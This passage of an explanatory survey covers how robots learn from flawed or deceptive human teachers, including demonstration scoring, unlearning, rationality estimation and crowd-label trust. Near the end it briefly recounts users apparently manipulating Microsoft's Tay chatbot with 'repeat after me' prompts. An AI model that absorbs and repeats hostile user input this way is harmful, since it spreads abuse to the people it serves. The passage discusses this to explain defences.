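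For a robot, the important f is the share of tasks it completes. That depends on how the world reacts to a long chain of actions, and nobody can differentiate the behaviour of a rope or a bin. Agia and colleagues get round this with a standard result from reinforcement learning. They run the trained policy a few dozen times, give each run a return R of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and compute how strongly each demonstration encouraged the actions the robot took in that run. The score of a demonstration ξ is

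average over runs of (R/H′) × Σ influence of ξ's actions on the run's actions,

where H′ is the number of steps in a run. A demonstration gains points by making the actions of successful runs more likely, and loses points by doing the same for failed runs. CUPID, the resulting method, removes the lowest scorers from a training set or picks the highest scorers from a new batch.

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated RoboMimic tasks with 300 demonstrations each, using 100 test runs for scoring. They also tested it on a real Franka arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task and 25 test runs. The results varied a lot between tasks. In "Transport", a two-armed task, a version of CUPID that also penalised erratic demonstrations beat the published benchmark policy with less than a third of the data. In "Lift", about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. In "Square",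 removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, even though a third of the operators were rated poor. A rival method selected demonstrations that people had graded more highly, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better.

On the real arm, CUPID raised the success rate at tying a figure-of-eight knot by 38%, averaged over removing old data and selecting new data. The other two real tasks show more clearly what CUPID detects. In one, the robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and the rest showed it being picked up and placed. The experimenters then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after curation the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.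 Curating with two measures of general quality made the problem worse, because they wrongly rated the more varied pick-and-place motions as poor.

The other task was to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. The robot learned this association and often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, which made the upper book fall. Removing the demonstrations that had strengthened the association raised success from 11 of 25 runs to 21 of 25.

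These are large gains, though 25 runs leave a wide margin of error. The derivation also assumes a smooth loss and a fully trained policy, which is only roughly true of deep networks, and scoring every demonstration takes about as much computation as training the policy. Some of that computation may be avoidable, since data that CUPID curated using small single-task policies also improved π₀, a large general-purpose robot model.

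### Trusted examples in place of test runs

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score recordings against a small set of validation demonstrations that already show the desired behaviour. A recording is good if training on it reduces the policy's loss on those examples. They drop the matrix H to save computation and compare gradients directly. If g(s, a) is the gradient of log π(a | s), scaled to length 1, then each recorded action scores

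max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all validation actions.

A recording's maximum similarity to any moment in the validation set can be a better score than its average similarity, because different moments of a task call for different actions. Suppose the validation set has ten moments, nine of carrying a mug and one of letting go. A recording of a clean release might have a similarity of 0.9 to the release and −0.1 to each of the others, which averages to zero. A bland reaching motion with a similarity of 0.2 to every moment would average higher, but the maximum ranks the release first, at 0.9 against 0.2. However, when the maximum is used, one bad moment among the trusted examples is enough to give a bad recording a high score.

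Lee and colleagues then average the scores over each demonstration and keep or drop the whole demonstration. When they selected individual actions instead, they kept selecting the same grasping moments and lost the reaching motions that lead up to a grasp.

| Task | Recordings | Kept | Success after curation | Success with an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin (simulated) | 100 successes, 100 failures | 100 | 99.2% | 76.0% |
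| Grasp a banana | 60 successes, 40 failures | 60 | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| Pick up and place a banana | 80 with other objects | 40 | 93.3% | 20% |

Each of these tests used ten trusted demonstrations. The earlier methods, Flow Retrieval in the first row and Behavior Retrieval in the others, select recordings that resemble the trusted ones in appearance or motion. In the third test, none of the recordings showed a banana, so the method had to identify which objects people handled in a useful way.

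The first two tests somewhat favoured the method, because the experimenters kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successful ones, a number that few robot owners know. In a fourth test, on opening a cabinet, Lee and colleagues replaced the trusted examples with 20 test runs of a policy trained on all 150 recordings, of which 5 runs succeeded and 15 failed. They scored each recording by its similarity to the successful runs minus its similarity to the failed ones, and kept 100 recordings. The robot trained on those 100 again did better than one trained on all 150.

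Lee and colleagues say that CUPID's scores are unstable because it sums over all moments. In their banana-grasping test, taking the maximum worked better than averaging, but they compared two versions of their own method, so the test does not show how CUPID would have done.

### Correcting a demonstration

Removing a flawed demonstration also removes whatever was right about it. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, by Sagheb and Losey, leaves the recording in place and lets the robot assume that the teacher meant a slightly different action. For every recorded action a, the method considers all actions within a radius Δ, and minimises

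−Σ Σ R(s, a′) log π(a′ | s),

where the inner sum runs over the nearby actions a′ and R expresses how likely each is to be the intended one. Several older methods are special cases with a radius of zero. Ordinary cloning sets R to 1, and the method of Beliaev and colleagues corresponds roughly to setting R to the demonstrator's expertise.

Sagheb and Losey take R from the policy, rescaled so that the probabilities inside the circle add up to one. The loss is then low whenever the policy gives high probability to any one action inside the circle. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, the policy learns actions that suit many neighbouring recordings at once.

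Suppose three people release a mug 12, 15 and 19 cm from the edge of the rack, from almost the same starting position. Ordinary cloning fits the policy to all three releases. If the method instead allows for an error of up to 4 cm in each one, any release point between 15 and 16 cm is consistent with all three, so one simple rule explains the data. The cupboard recordings are a metre away, too far for this allowance to change them. The method can correct a slip of the hand but not a demonstration with the wrong goal, and Sagheb and Losey recommend it only when all the teachers are trying to teach the same task.

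Twenty people played air hockey with a robot arm and a joystick. After a few minutes of practice, each person gave two minutes of demonstrations, including misses and off-centre hits. The robot then trained on random samples containing 10 to 160 seconds of play. With the new method, it hit the puck more often than with three other methods trained on the same data, and it needed less time and movement per hit. One of the three was a simplified version of Beliaev and colleagues' method that had no information about who gave each demonstration, so the comparison puts skill estimation at a disadvantage.

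The method's performance depends on the radius. At zero, the method is ordinary cloning, and if the radius is very large, the robot can satisfy the loss with any consistent action, even a useless one. In simulations with data from the same 20 people, performance rose and then fell as the radius grew. A radius that is far too large can make the robot perform worse than plain cloning does. Training also took about five times as long. The experiments used small networks and actions with few dimensions, so they provide little evidence about the large models discussed below.

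Another way to repair data is to find the suspicious parts and replace them. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) checks states and actions separately for outliers. If one looks corrupted and the other looks sound, a generative model trained on the sound data reconstructs the corrupted one from the other. The outlier test compares each sample with its nearest neighbours instead of the whole dataset, to avoid rejecting rare but essential actions such as grasps. The method always marks half of the samples as noisy, so it relies on at least half being clean. It did better than existing methods in simulated arm, hand and walking tasks, but it suits sensor glitches and jitter more than a teacher's bad habits.

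### Keeping everything and labelling it

Bad data can be useful to a robot if it is marked as bad. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies this idea to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who take over the controls.

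A second network, the value function, predicts from the scene how long the robot will take to finish, or whether it will fail. It learns from past episodes that people have labelled as successes or failures. An action's advantage is how much better things went than predicted. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and the value function predicts 40 more steps. Ten steps later it predicts 25. The robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10, so the advantage is +5. If the prediction had risen to 45 because the shirt slipped, the advantage would be −15.

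RECAP reduces this number to a yes-or-no label, "improvement" or "no improvement", and feeds it to the policy as an extra input during training. The policy trains on all the data and learns what people and robots do under each label. When the robot is in use, the policy always gets the label "improvement".

Bayes' rule shows why conditioning a policy on improvement helps. Suppose that 70 of 100 recorded mug placements went to the dishwasher and 30 to the cupboard, and that the value function marked 60 of the dishwasher placements and 5 of the cupboard placements as improvements. Ordinary cloning would reproduce the 70:30 split, while a policy conditioned on improvement would choose the dishwasher with probability 60/65, or about 92%. With a perfect value function and the right way of turning advantages into probabilities, a conditioned policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the behaviour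 in the data.

Amin and colleagues preferred labelling the data to weighting or filtering it, which discards much of the data or makes it count for very little. They also wanted to go beyond imitation, because an imitating policy can at best match its demonstrations. They trained the robot on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then let it practise. On some of the hardest tasks, it completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The company measured these results itself. They reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how much the labelling alone contributed.

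The labels are only as good as the value function. If it measures time to completion, a person's slow, careful handling of a fragile mug gets the label "no improvement", and the robot learns not to handle the mug that way. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out one safeguard in RECAP. The procedure alternates between collecting a batch of data and updating the policy, so engineers can test each new version on the robot before it gathers more data.

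### What each approach needs in advance

None of these methods gets its standard of quality for free.

| Approach | Fate of a flawed demonstration | Needed in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill estimation | Counts for less | Who gave each demonstration | Mistakes that most people share |
| CUPID | Removed | 25 to 100 test runs, marked as success or failure | Failures that don't occur in the test runs |
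| *Quality over Quantity* | Removed | Ten or more trusted demonstrations, or test runs | Good strategies absent from the trusted set |
| *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* | Shifted slightly | A suitable radius and a shared goal | Errors larger than the radius |
| Advantage conditioning | Kept with a label | Outcome labels and a value function | Whatever the value function doesn't measure |

For a household robot with few users, the names are easy to record, and test runs are practical if a failure breaks nothing. Where failure is dangerous, trusted demonstrations are probably the better choice, because the method works without the robot having to fail. All five approaches were designed to handle honest mistakes. Someone could deliberately design false data to score well, and none of the experiments above shows how large a share of such data the robot could tolerate.

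### Why single scores don't add up

CUPID and *Quality over Quantity* score demonstrations one at a time, but the robot learns from them together. In the mug example, the influence formula predicts that removing one cupboard recording shifts the release point by 7 cm. Adding three such shifts predicts that removing all three recordings would move it from 30 cm to 9 cm. It actually moves to 0 cm, because each removal gives the remaining cupboard recordings more weight in the average.

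Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two recordings show the only good way to lift a heavy pan, the robot needs only one of them, so both may get low scores. If the method then removes both, the robot loses the skill. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores such interactions between demonstrations, which they say can limit the gains when the selected set is large. Keeping whole demonstrations, as Lee and colleagues do, preserves the variety within a task but doesn't stop the method from choosing ten near-identical demonstrations.

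There are more than 10⁸¹ ways to choose 100 demonstrations out of 300, far too many to check. A practical compromise is to remove a small batch, retrain, and score the rest again. This takes more computation than scoring the demonstrations only once, but it keeps the scores up to date as the set shrinks. Neither method determines how many demonstrations to remove. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several sizes, and the contrast between "Lift" and "Square" suggests that the right number has to be found by testing the robot.

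### When the bad demonstration turns up later

Sometimes nobody notices a problem with a demonstration until after training, or a person withdraws permission to use their recordings. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the trained policy instead, an approach called unlearning.

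In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits work. They recorded 130 demonstrations of an arm carrying a cup to a target, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place and knock things over. They compared several remedies from the same 20 starting positions, and people judged the videos without knowing which policy they were watching. One remedy, "redirect", trains the policy towards clean actions at the point where the bad demonstrations branch off from the good ones. Another, "gradient ascent", makes the policy worse at predicting the bad demonstrations. A third continues training on the good data.

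| Policy | Successes out of 20, small model (ACT) | Successes out of 20, large model (π₀.₅) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| More training on good data | 9 | 18 |
| Redirect | 18 | 17 |
| Retrained without the 30 | 20 | 19 |

Redirect nearly matches retraining in how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues then ran a membership attack, which uses a policy's errors to infer whether it was trained on a given demonstration. A score of 1 means the attack perfectly separates the 30 bad demonstrations from ones not used in training, and 0.5 is chance. The attack scored 1.000 on the small model both before and after the redirect, but averaged 0.639 on retrained versions. The redirect had changed the policy around the moment of release, which made up less than a tenth of the frames in the bad demonstrations, and left most of the other frames memorised.

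Gradient ascent could lower the attack's score to the level of a retrained policy, but the robot still failed most of the time. The same procedure gave quite different results on two other copies of the model. Li and colleagues also compared the edited small models with 19 retrained ones, using the tests of behaviour and memory together, and found that every edited model differed from all 19.

The right remedy depends on why someone wants the demonstration removed. If the aim is to stop the robot knocking over cups, a redirect may be enough. It only works if the bad demonstrations start out like good ones and go wrong at an identifiable point, which they did not do in one of the simulated tasks. If a person has withdrawn consent, a redirect is not enough, because the edited policy still contains traces of their data. Retraining was the only remedy in the study that removed those traces.

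Even the repair of behaviour is hard to confirm by testing. Before any edit, the large model failed from 18 of the 20 starting positions, but someone who tested only the other two would have seen nothing wrong.

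## Can a robot tell a human mistake from its own misunderstanding?

Engineers can curate recorded data in bulk before a robot starts work, but a robot that is already carrying something has to react to a single push. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and the woman sitting there pushes the arm away from herself. Her push also happens to lower the cup a little. The robot's reward function depends on the cup's height above the table but not on its distance from people. If the robot assumes that every push concerns something in its reward function, it will infer that she wants the cup lower, and will carry it lower but just as close to her.

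*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) starts from a case like this one. Anyone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed it down, so the robot has no good explanation for a mostly sideways push. The woman may have slipped, or she may care about something for which the robot has no feature (a measurable quantity, such as height, that its reward function can depend on). Keeping a belief instead of a single best guess doesn't solve the problem, because a belief only divides probability among the goals the robot can represent, and here none of them is right.

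### How much effort did the push waste?

The proposed remedy uses the rationality parameter β. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it afresh for every push. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A path ξ has the cost θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ adds up each feature along the path and θ holds the weights. The person wants a low-cost path but also wants to save effort, so the probability of a push u is proportional to

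exp(−β(θ·Φ(ξᵤ) + λ‖u‖²)),

where ξᵤ is the path after the push and λ is the weight on effort. This is the Boltzmann model again, with pushes as the options.

Estimating θ and β together takes too long while the arm is moving. The robot therefore compares the actual push with u*, the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. All pushes with the same effect on the features have the same θ·Φ, so that term cancels and only the effort remains. After an approximation, the log-likelihood of β is

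−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant,

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Setting the slope to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The denominator measures wasted effort. For simplicity, suppose pushes have two dimensions, down and sideways, and λ is 1. The woman pushes 1 unit down and 4 units sideways, so ‖u‖² is 17. One unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so ‖u*‖² is 1 and β̂ is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If someone pushes 1 unit down and half a unit sideways, the waste is 0.25 and β̂ is 4.

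The robot also has to know which values count as low. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one particular feature of an arm's motion, such as the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot did or did not have that feature. The estimates were significantly higher when it did, and their spread in each case lets the robot turn a new β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. The learning rule becomes

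θ′ = θ − αw(Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)),

where α is the learning rate and w is the probability that the robot's features explain the push, given both β̂ and the change in the path. Ordinary methods set w to 1. If α is 0.1 and the push reduces the height feature by 2, an ordinary robot raises its weight on height by 0.2. With w at 0.05, it raises the weight by only 0.01.

Twelve people then tried both rules on an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new rule produced significantly lower regret, meaning that the features of the robot's path were closer to those of the desired path. When the robot had the feature, the two rules did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.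 This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false about height but leaves the cup tilted. The sample was also small and favourable, with ten of the 12 having technical backgrounds and everyone seeing the desired motion before trying to teach it.

### When a low β misleads

A follow-up paper by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applies the idea to whole demonstrations. Here the robot has time to update a joint belief over θ and β:

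b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β).

The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features (efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All 19 weight vectors had the same magnitude, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same predictions. Twelve people guided the arm as it brought a cup down from a shelf to the table.

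| What people tried to show | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with a high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear goal, and a very low β |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from another starting point | No | From some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with a high β |
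| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, the right goal from all 12 |

The method worked as intended in the first two cases. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. A wrong explanation therefore fitted those paths well, and the robot misunderstood those people with high confidence. In the last case, the robot made the opposite error and took most people's demonstrations for noisy ones. Its table feature added up the distance from the table at every moment, so the best path by that measure dropped to the tabletop at once and stayed there. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually, as one normally would.

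A low β can mean that the person slipped, that the robot lacks a feature, or that it defines a feature differently from how people understand it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong set of goals from a wrong model of how people choose. They recommend more varied demonstrations, since a wrong goal is less likely to fit all of them. But a richer set of possible goals makes detection harder, because one of the wrong goals is more likely to fit.

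Repeated pushes also provide some evidence, because slips vary, whereas a woman who wants the coffee away from her will keep pushing it away. But an unskilled teacher can repeat a mistake just as consistently. While the robot is unsure, it can ignore the push or stop to ask for clarification. Ignoring the push is fine if it was a slip, but if the robot's model is missing a feature, it will still be missing afterward, which is one reason to ask.

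### Checking the teacher against the task

The robot can also compare what a teacher says with how the task turns out. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, assume that errors cluster in particular situations. For example, someone who doesn't know how far the robot's arm can bend may give bad feedback near the limits of its joints and good feedback everywhere else. Trusting that person less in every situation would waste the good feedback.

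In their algorithm, REPaIR, the robot learns by trial and error from a task reward that is correct but sparse, such as +100 for finishing. A teacher meanwhile calls individual actions good or bad. For each combination of situation, action and verdict, the robot records Rₘₐₓ, the highest total reward of any attempt that included it. Its trust in the verdict "good" is

t = (Rₘₐₓ − lowest Rₘₐₓ) / (highest Rₘₐₓ − lowest Rₘₐₓ),

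and its trust in "bad" is 1 minus that fraction. The robot keeps a verdict if trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower one, and ignores it in between.

Suppose the recorded values run from −10 to 90 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35, as they were for one of the learning algorithms tested. If the teacher praises an action whose best attempt earned 60, trust is 0.7 and the robot keeps the praise. If the best attempt earned 20, trust is 0.3 and the robot ignores the praise. If the teacher calls an action from the attempt that earned 90 bad, trust is 0 and the robot treats the action as good.

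Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated sorting task with three existing algorithms and six levels of teacher quality, from always wrong to always right. Each algorithm has a trust setting that designers normally choose in advance. With one fixed setting, REPaIR matched or beat most of the settings tried without it in 16 of the 18 combinations of algorithm and teacher quality. Both exceptions involved perfect teachers, for whom trusting everything works best. They also tested REPaIR on a real arm learning to grasp a cup, but a vision system acted as the teacher, and its errors came mostly from the arm blocking the camera. REPaIR had the best average over five runs, though the differences were not statistically significant. The paper therefore provides no direct evidence of how the method handles human errors.

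REPaIR assumes that the task reward is correct, so it treats every clear conflict between reward and feedback as the teacher's mistake. If the task reward gives full marks for putting any mug in the dishwasher, and the owner says it was bad to put in the gold-rimmed mug from the first section, REPaIR can end up reversing her feedback, although she is right. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that they need this assumption, citing an earlier theoretical result that an imperfect teacher alone cannot reveal which behaviour is wanted.

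Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, also use the teacher's manner as evidence. Their robot scores advice on how well it worked out, how consistent it is, and whether the person's response time and facial movement suggest they were unsure. The robot's trust in the advice is the lowest of the three scores. If someone gave the same advice on 8 of the last 10 occasions in a given situation, the consistency score is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6.

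In a simulated grid world, the teacher gave wrong advice in only one place. When the wrong advice varied, a robot that judged advice by both outcomes and consistency learned faster than one that gradually lowered its trust in all advice alike. When the teacher always gave the same wrong advice, using outcomes and consistency made no discernible difference. Adding simulated signs of hesitation sped up learning in that case too. But someone who is confidently wrong would show no such signs, and neither would someone who is right about a feature the robot lacks.

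### A more forgiving learning rule

The β method learns little from a push that doesn't make sense. *StROL* takes the opposite approach and tries to learn the right thing from it anyway. Mehta, Meng and colleagues, in *StROL*, treat learning as a series of steps, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αg, where g depends on the human's latest action. If the true preference is θ* and the current error is e = θ* − θₜ, a step helps when it leaves a smaller error:

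‖e − αg‖² < ‖e‖², which is the same as α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0.

Suppose there is only one weight, its true value is 1 and the robot's estimate is 0. Any step between 0 and 2 brings the estimate closer to the true value. If the person pushes too hard and causes a step of 2.5, the error grows from 1 to 1.5, and the next correction may send the estimate too far the other way.

StROL replaces g with g + ĝ, where ĝ is a correction from a neural network. Before anyone uses the robot, the designers draw possible preferences from a prior, a distribution of how likely each preference is. A program works out the ideal push for each preference and adds random error. Training then adjusts the network to make the left side of the second inequality as negative as possible over these examples. In a case with a laptop on the table, the prior assumes people probably want the arm either to go straight to its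 goal or to avoid the laptop. After training, a range of similar pushes leads the robot to the same one of these two preferences, whereas the original rule gave inconsistent results.

Twelve people taught three tasks to a real robot arm using StROL, the β method and a rule that changes one feature at a time. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm, and its final path had lower regret. Mehta and colleagues note that the β method can learn nothing from a very noisy person because it ignores inputs that are far from optimal. But the robot had a feature for everything people were asked to teach, so the study did not test the problem the β method was designed to solve.

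The designers must supply a good prior or a good model of human error. The prior in the study included the right preferences for two of the three tasks. In a simulated arm task with the wrong prior, StROL did about as well as the older methods. If StROL's correction is too strong, it pulls the robot towards the expected preferences and people can no longer teach it anything else. Mehta and colleagues therefore limit the correction to the size of the original step.

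In the coffee example, the β method would mostly ignore the woman's push, while StROL would treat it as a clumsy attempt to correct height or some other feature the robot already knows. StROL works better if the robot's list of features is complete. If the list lacks the feature she meant, the β method is safer, because StROL would attribute her push to the wrong feature and learn from it.

### Asking for the reason

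A person can often clear up the confusion by briefly giving a reason. "Cupboard" alone could be a mistake, but by adding "because of the gold rim", the person tells the robot what to look at. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach such reasons to comparisons. In their example, a robot always sees a large red box beside a small blue one, and a person always prefers the large one. From the comparisons alone, the robot can't tell whether the person prefers large boxes or red ones.

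Their method, ReCouPLe, describes each recorded motion τ by a list of numbers φ(τ). A language model converts the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, and the reward is φ(τ)·θ. The method then splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the direction of the reason,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ,

and a remainder φ⊥. Training requires the reward from φ∥ to predict the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference between the two motions' rewards from φ⊥, so that nothing except the stated reason accounts for the preference.

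Suppose the lists have two entries, the reason "it is larger" is ψ = (1, 0), and θ is (0.8, 0.6). The preferred motion is (2, 1) and the other is (1, 0), so their rewards are 2.2 and 0.8. The reason accounts for 0.8 of the 1.4 difference, and the remaining 0.6 here reflects colour. The penalty is 0.6² = 0.36, and training reduces it by making colour matter less.

In simulated tests with cubes, the larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in another. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. In the two-task version, a model given no reasons predicted 60% of preferences correctly when picking up a cube and 82% when placing one, while the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 82% and 94%. With four tasks, however, the stricter version scored 86% on pulling a cube, compared with 91% for the model given no reasons. ReCouPLe still predicted 78% of preferences correctly in the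 picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

A program generated all these reasons, and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or hard to obtain. People can be wrong about why they prefer something, so a reason is another human input that may be mistaken. The robot must also be able to perceive what the reason refers to. If its camera cannot make out a gold rim, hearing about the rim helps little, although the robot could at least learn that its own model is at fault.

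### Why watching people is not enough

Even a robot with every feature and unlimited observations couldn't work out a person's goals from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns a person's goals into actions, and prove that behaviour doesn't determine the two separately. For example, a perfect maximiser of a reward R acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R.

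Suppose somebody puts rinsed mugs in the cupboard 98% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, they may value the cupboard at 10 and the dishwasher at −10, with β = 0.2, or they may have the opposite values and a β of −0.2, so that they nearly always choose what they like less. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so both explanations give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many mugs the robot observes.

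Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to rule out the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd. "This person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly" is also a simple explanation, and it leaves no room for mistakes. An accurate account of human goals is more complicated because it must also list human weaknesses. A robot therefore needs some assumption about what counts as an error, which it cannot get from behaviour alone.

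Roboticists usually make the assumption without comment by requiring β to be zero or more, which rules out the second explanation of the mugs. The rule is sensible for most teachers, but it comes from the designers.

Even with such an assumption, the model of human choice can be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny errors in this model can, in the worst case, produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. For example, under the Boltzmann model, the reward gap between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one, divided by β. If β is 0.2 and a person picks the worse option once in a thousand times, the inferred gap is ln(999)/0.2, or about 35. But if almost all of those choices were lapses of attention, which the model leaves out, and the person would otherwise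 pick the worse option once in a million times, the true gap is about 69. The model is wrong about the probability of the worse choice by less than one in a thousand, yet the inferred gap is half the true one. The error grows without limit as deliberate choices of the worse option become rarer.

More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also found that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Roughly, these assumptions require that reward functions close to the best one fit the evidence noticeably worse. The example above breaks this condition, because once a gap is large, making it larger hardly changes what the person does. Better models of people are therefore worth having, but a robot should be cautious about conclusions that depend on very rare choices.

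The other reply is to use evidence besides ordinary behaviour. REPaIR uses a task reward, Scherf and colleagues use signs of hesitation, and Hwang and colleagues use stated reasons. Each requires a further assumption, for example that people's reasons are usually sincere. Bobu and colleagues used a more direct method in their calibration experiment. They told people which feature to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features should be able to explain. A household robot could do the same by asking a new user to teach it a few tasks with an agreed goal and recording how far the lessons are from that goal. The results would be useful only if the user makes similar mistakes when teaching the robot their own goals.

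## How can a robot recognise people who mislead it on purpose?

Practice lessons with an agreed goal help only if the user wants the robot to learn, and some people don't. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds on social media. The company shut it down within 24 hours because it had begun to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. According to *Tay*, a BBC news report from that week, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld noted that the company's head of research had not explained how the attack worked, but many people believed that users had told the bot to "repeat after me" and that it then added the phrases to its vocabulary. Strangers clearly will join forces against a chatbot, but we can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it only repeated.

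People interfere with robots in public places too. Children in a shopping mall swore at a social robot, kept blocking its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Such behaviour has led to research on how a robot might get away, including *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier cases in which children found they could disrupt a robot's movement by playing with its sensors. In a field study of delivery robots, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), pedestrians fiddled with the robots' antennas and opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

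Few of these people were trying to teach a robot anything false. Most of the 23 children from the mall who were interviewed had been curious about the robot's reactions or had enjoyed abusing it. But a robot that treats every touch as a correction would still learn from them.

### What a liar can tell the robot

A known liar can be as informative as an honest person, because the robot can reverse the liar's answers. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, turn this into a score for people who label data online. Applied to the mug, let s be the chance that a person says "dishwasher" when the dishwasher is right, and t the chance that they say "cupboard" when the cupboard is right. The score is

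(s + t − 1)².

An honest person with s and t at 0.9 scores 0.8², or 0.64, and a liar with both at 0.1 gets the same score, since (−0.8)² is also 0.64. Someone who answers by tossing a coin scores 0, as does someone who always says "dishwasher" (s = 1, t = 0). The person who always says "dishwasher" would be right in 70% of households like this one but give the robot no information, so the share of correct answers is a poor guide to a teacher's value.

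Strangers are harder, because the robot doesn't know whether to reverse their answers. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be the honest person or the liar. The expected accuracy of the next answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the answer doesn't change the robot's belief.

The robot can find out more by asking a check question, whose answer it already knows. An honest person gets it right nine times in ten and a liar once in ten, so after one correct reply the probability that the stranger is honest is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The expected accuracy of the next reply rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, well above the 0.7 that a speaker needs to overturn the robot's plan for the mug. A second correct reply would raise it to 0.89. A wrong reply to the first check would have lowered it to 0.18, which is just as useful, since the robot would then reverse the stranger's answers.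 Before subtracting the penalty for asking, one check followed by one real question raises the robot's expected reward from 4 to 6.4. Online labelling services use much the same method. CrowdFlower, for example, mixed items with known labels into people's work, as Raykar and Yu mention.

If the robot has no known answers to check people against, it can compare them with each other. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, build on a standard procedure that first treats the majority's answer to each question as true and measures each person's accuracy against it. The procedure then re-estimates the answers, weighting each person's vote by their accuracy, and repeats both steps with the new answers until the estimates stop changing. Somebody who agrees with the majority one time in ten gets an accuracy of 0.1, so in the next round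 their vote for an answer counts as evidence against it. Raykar and Yu's version also drops people who seem to answer at random.

This procedure works if most people are honest. If most of them lie, it starts from the liars' answers and reverses the honest ones. The answers are equally consistent with an honest majority and a lying one, just as behaviour alone is consistent with both maximising a reward and minimising its opposite.

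Liars can also coordinate, as Tay's attackers did. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes people who answer without effort from those who give wrong answers on purpose, and warns of particular damage to methods that assume each person answers independently. Suppose three visitors with good records agree beforehand to say "cupboard". A robot that treats them as three independent speakers, each 90% accurate, multiplies its odds by 9 three times and becomes 99.7% sure of the cupboard. If it counted them as one speaker, it would be 79% sure.

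### Honest until it matters

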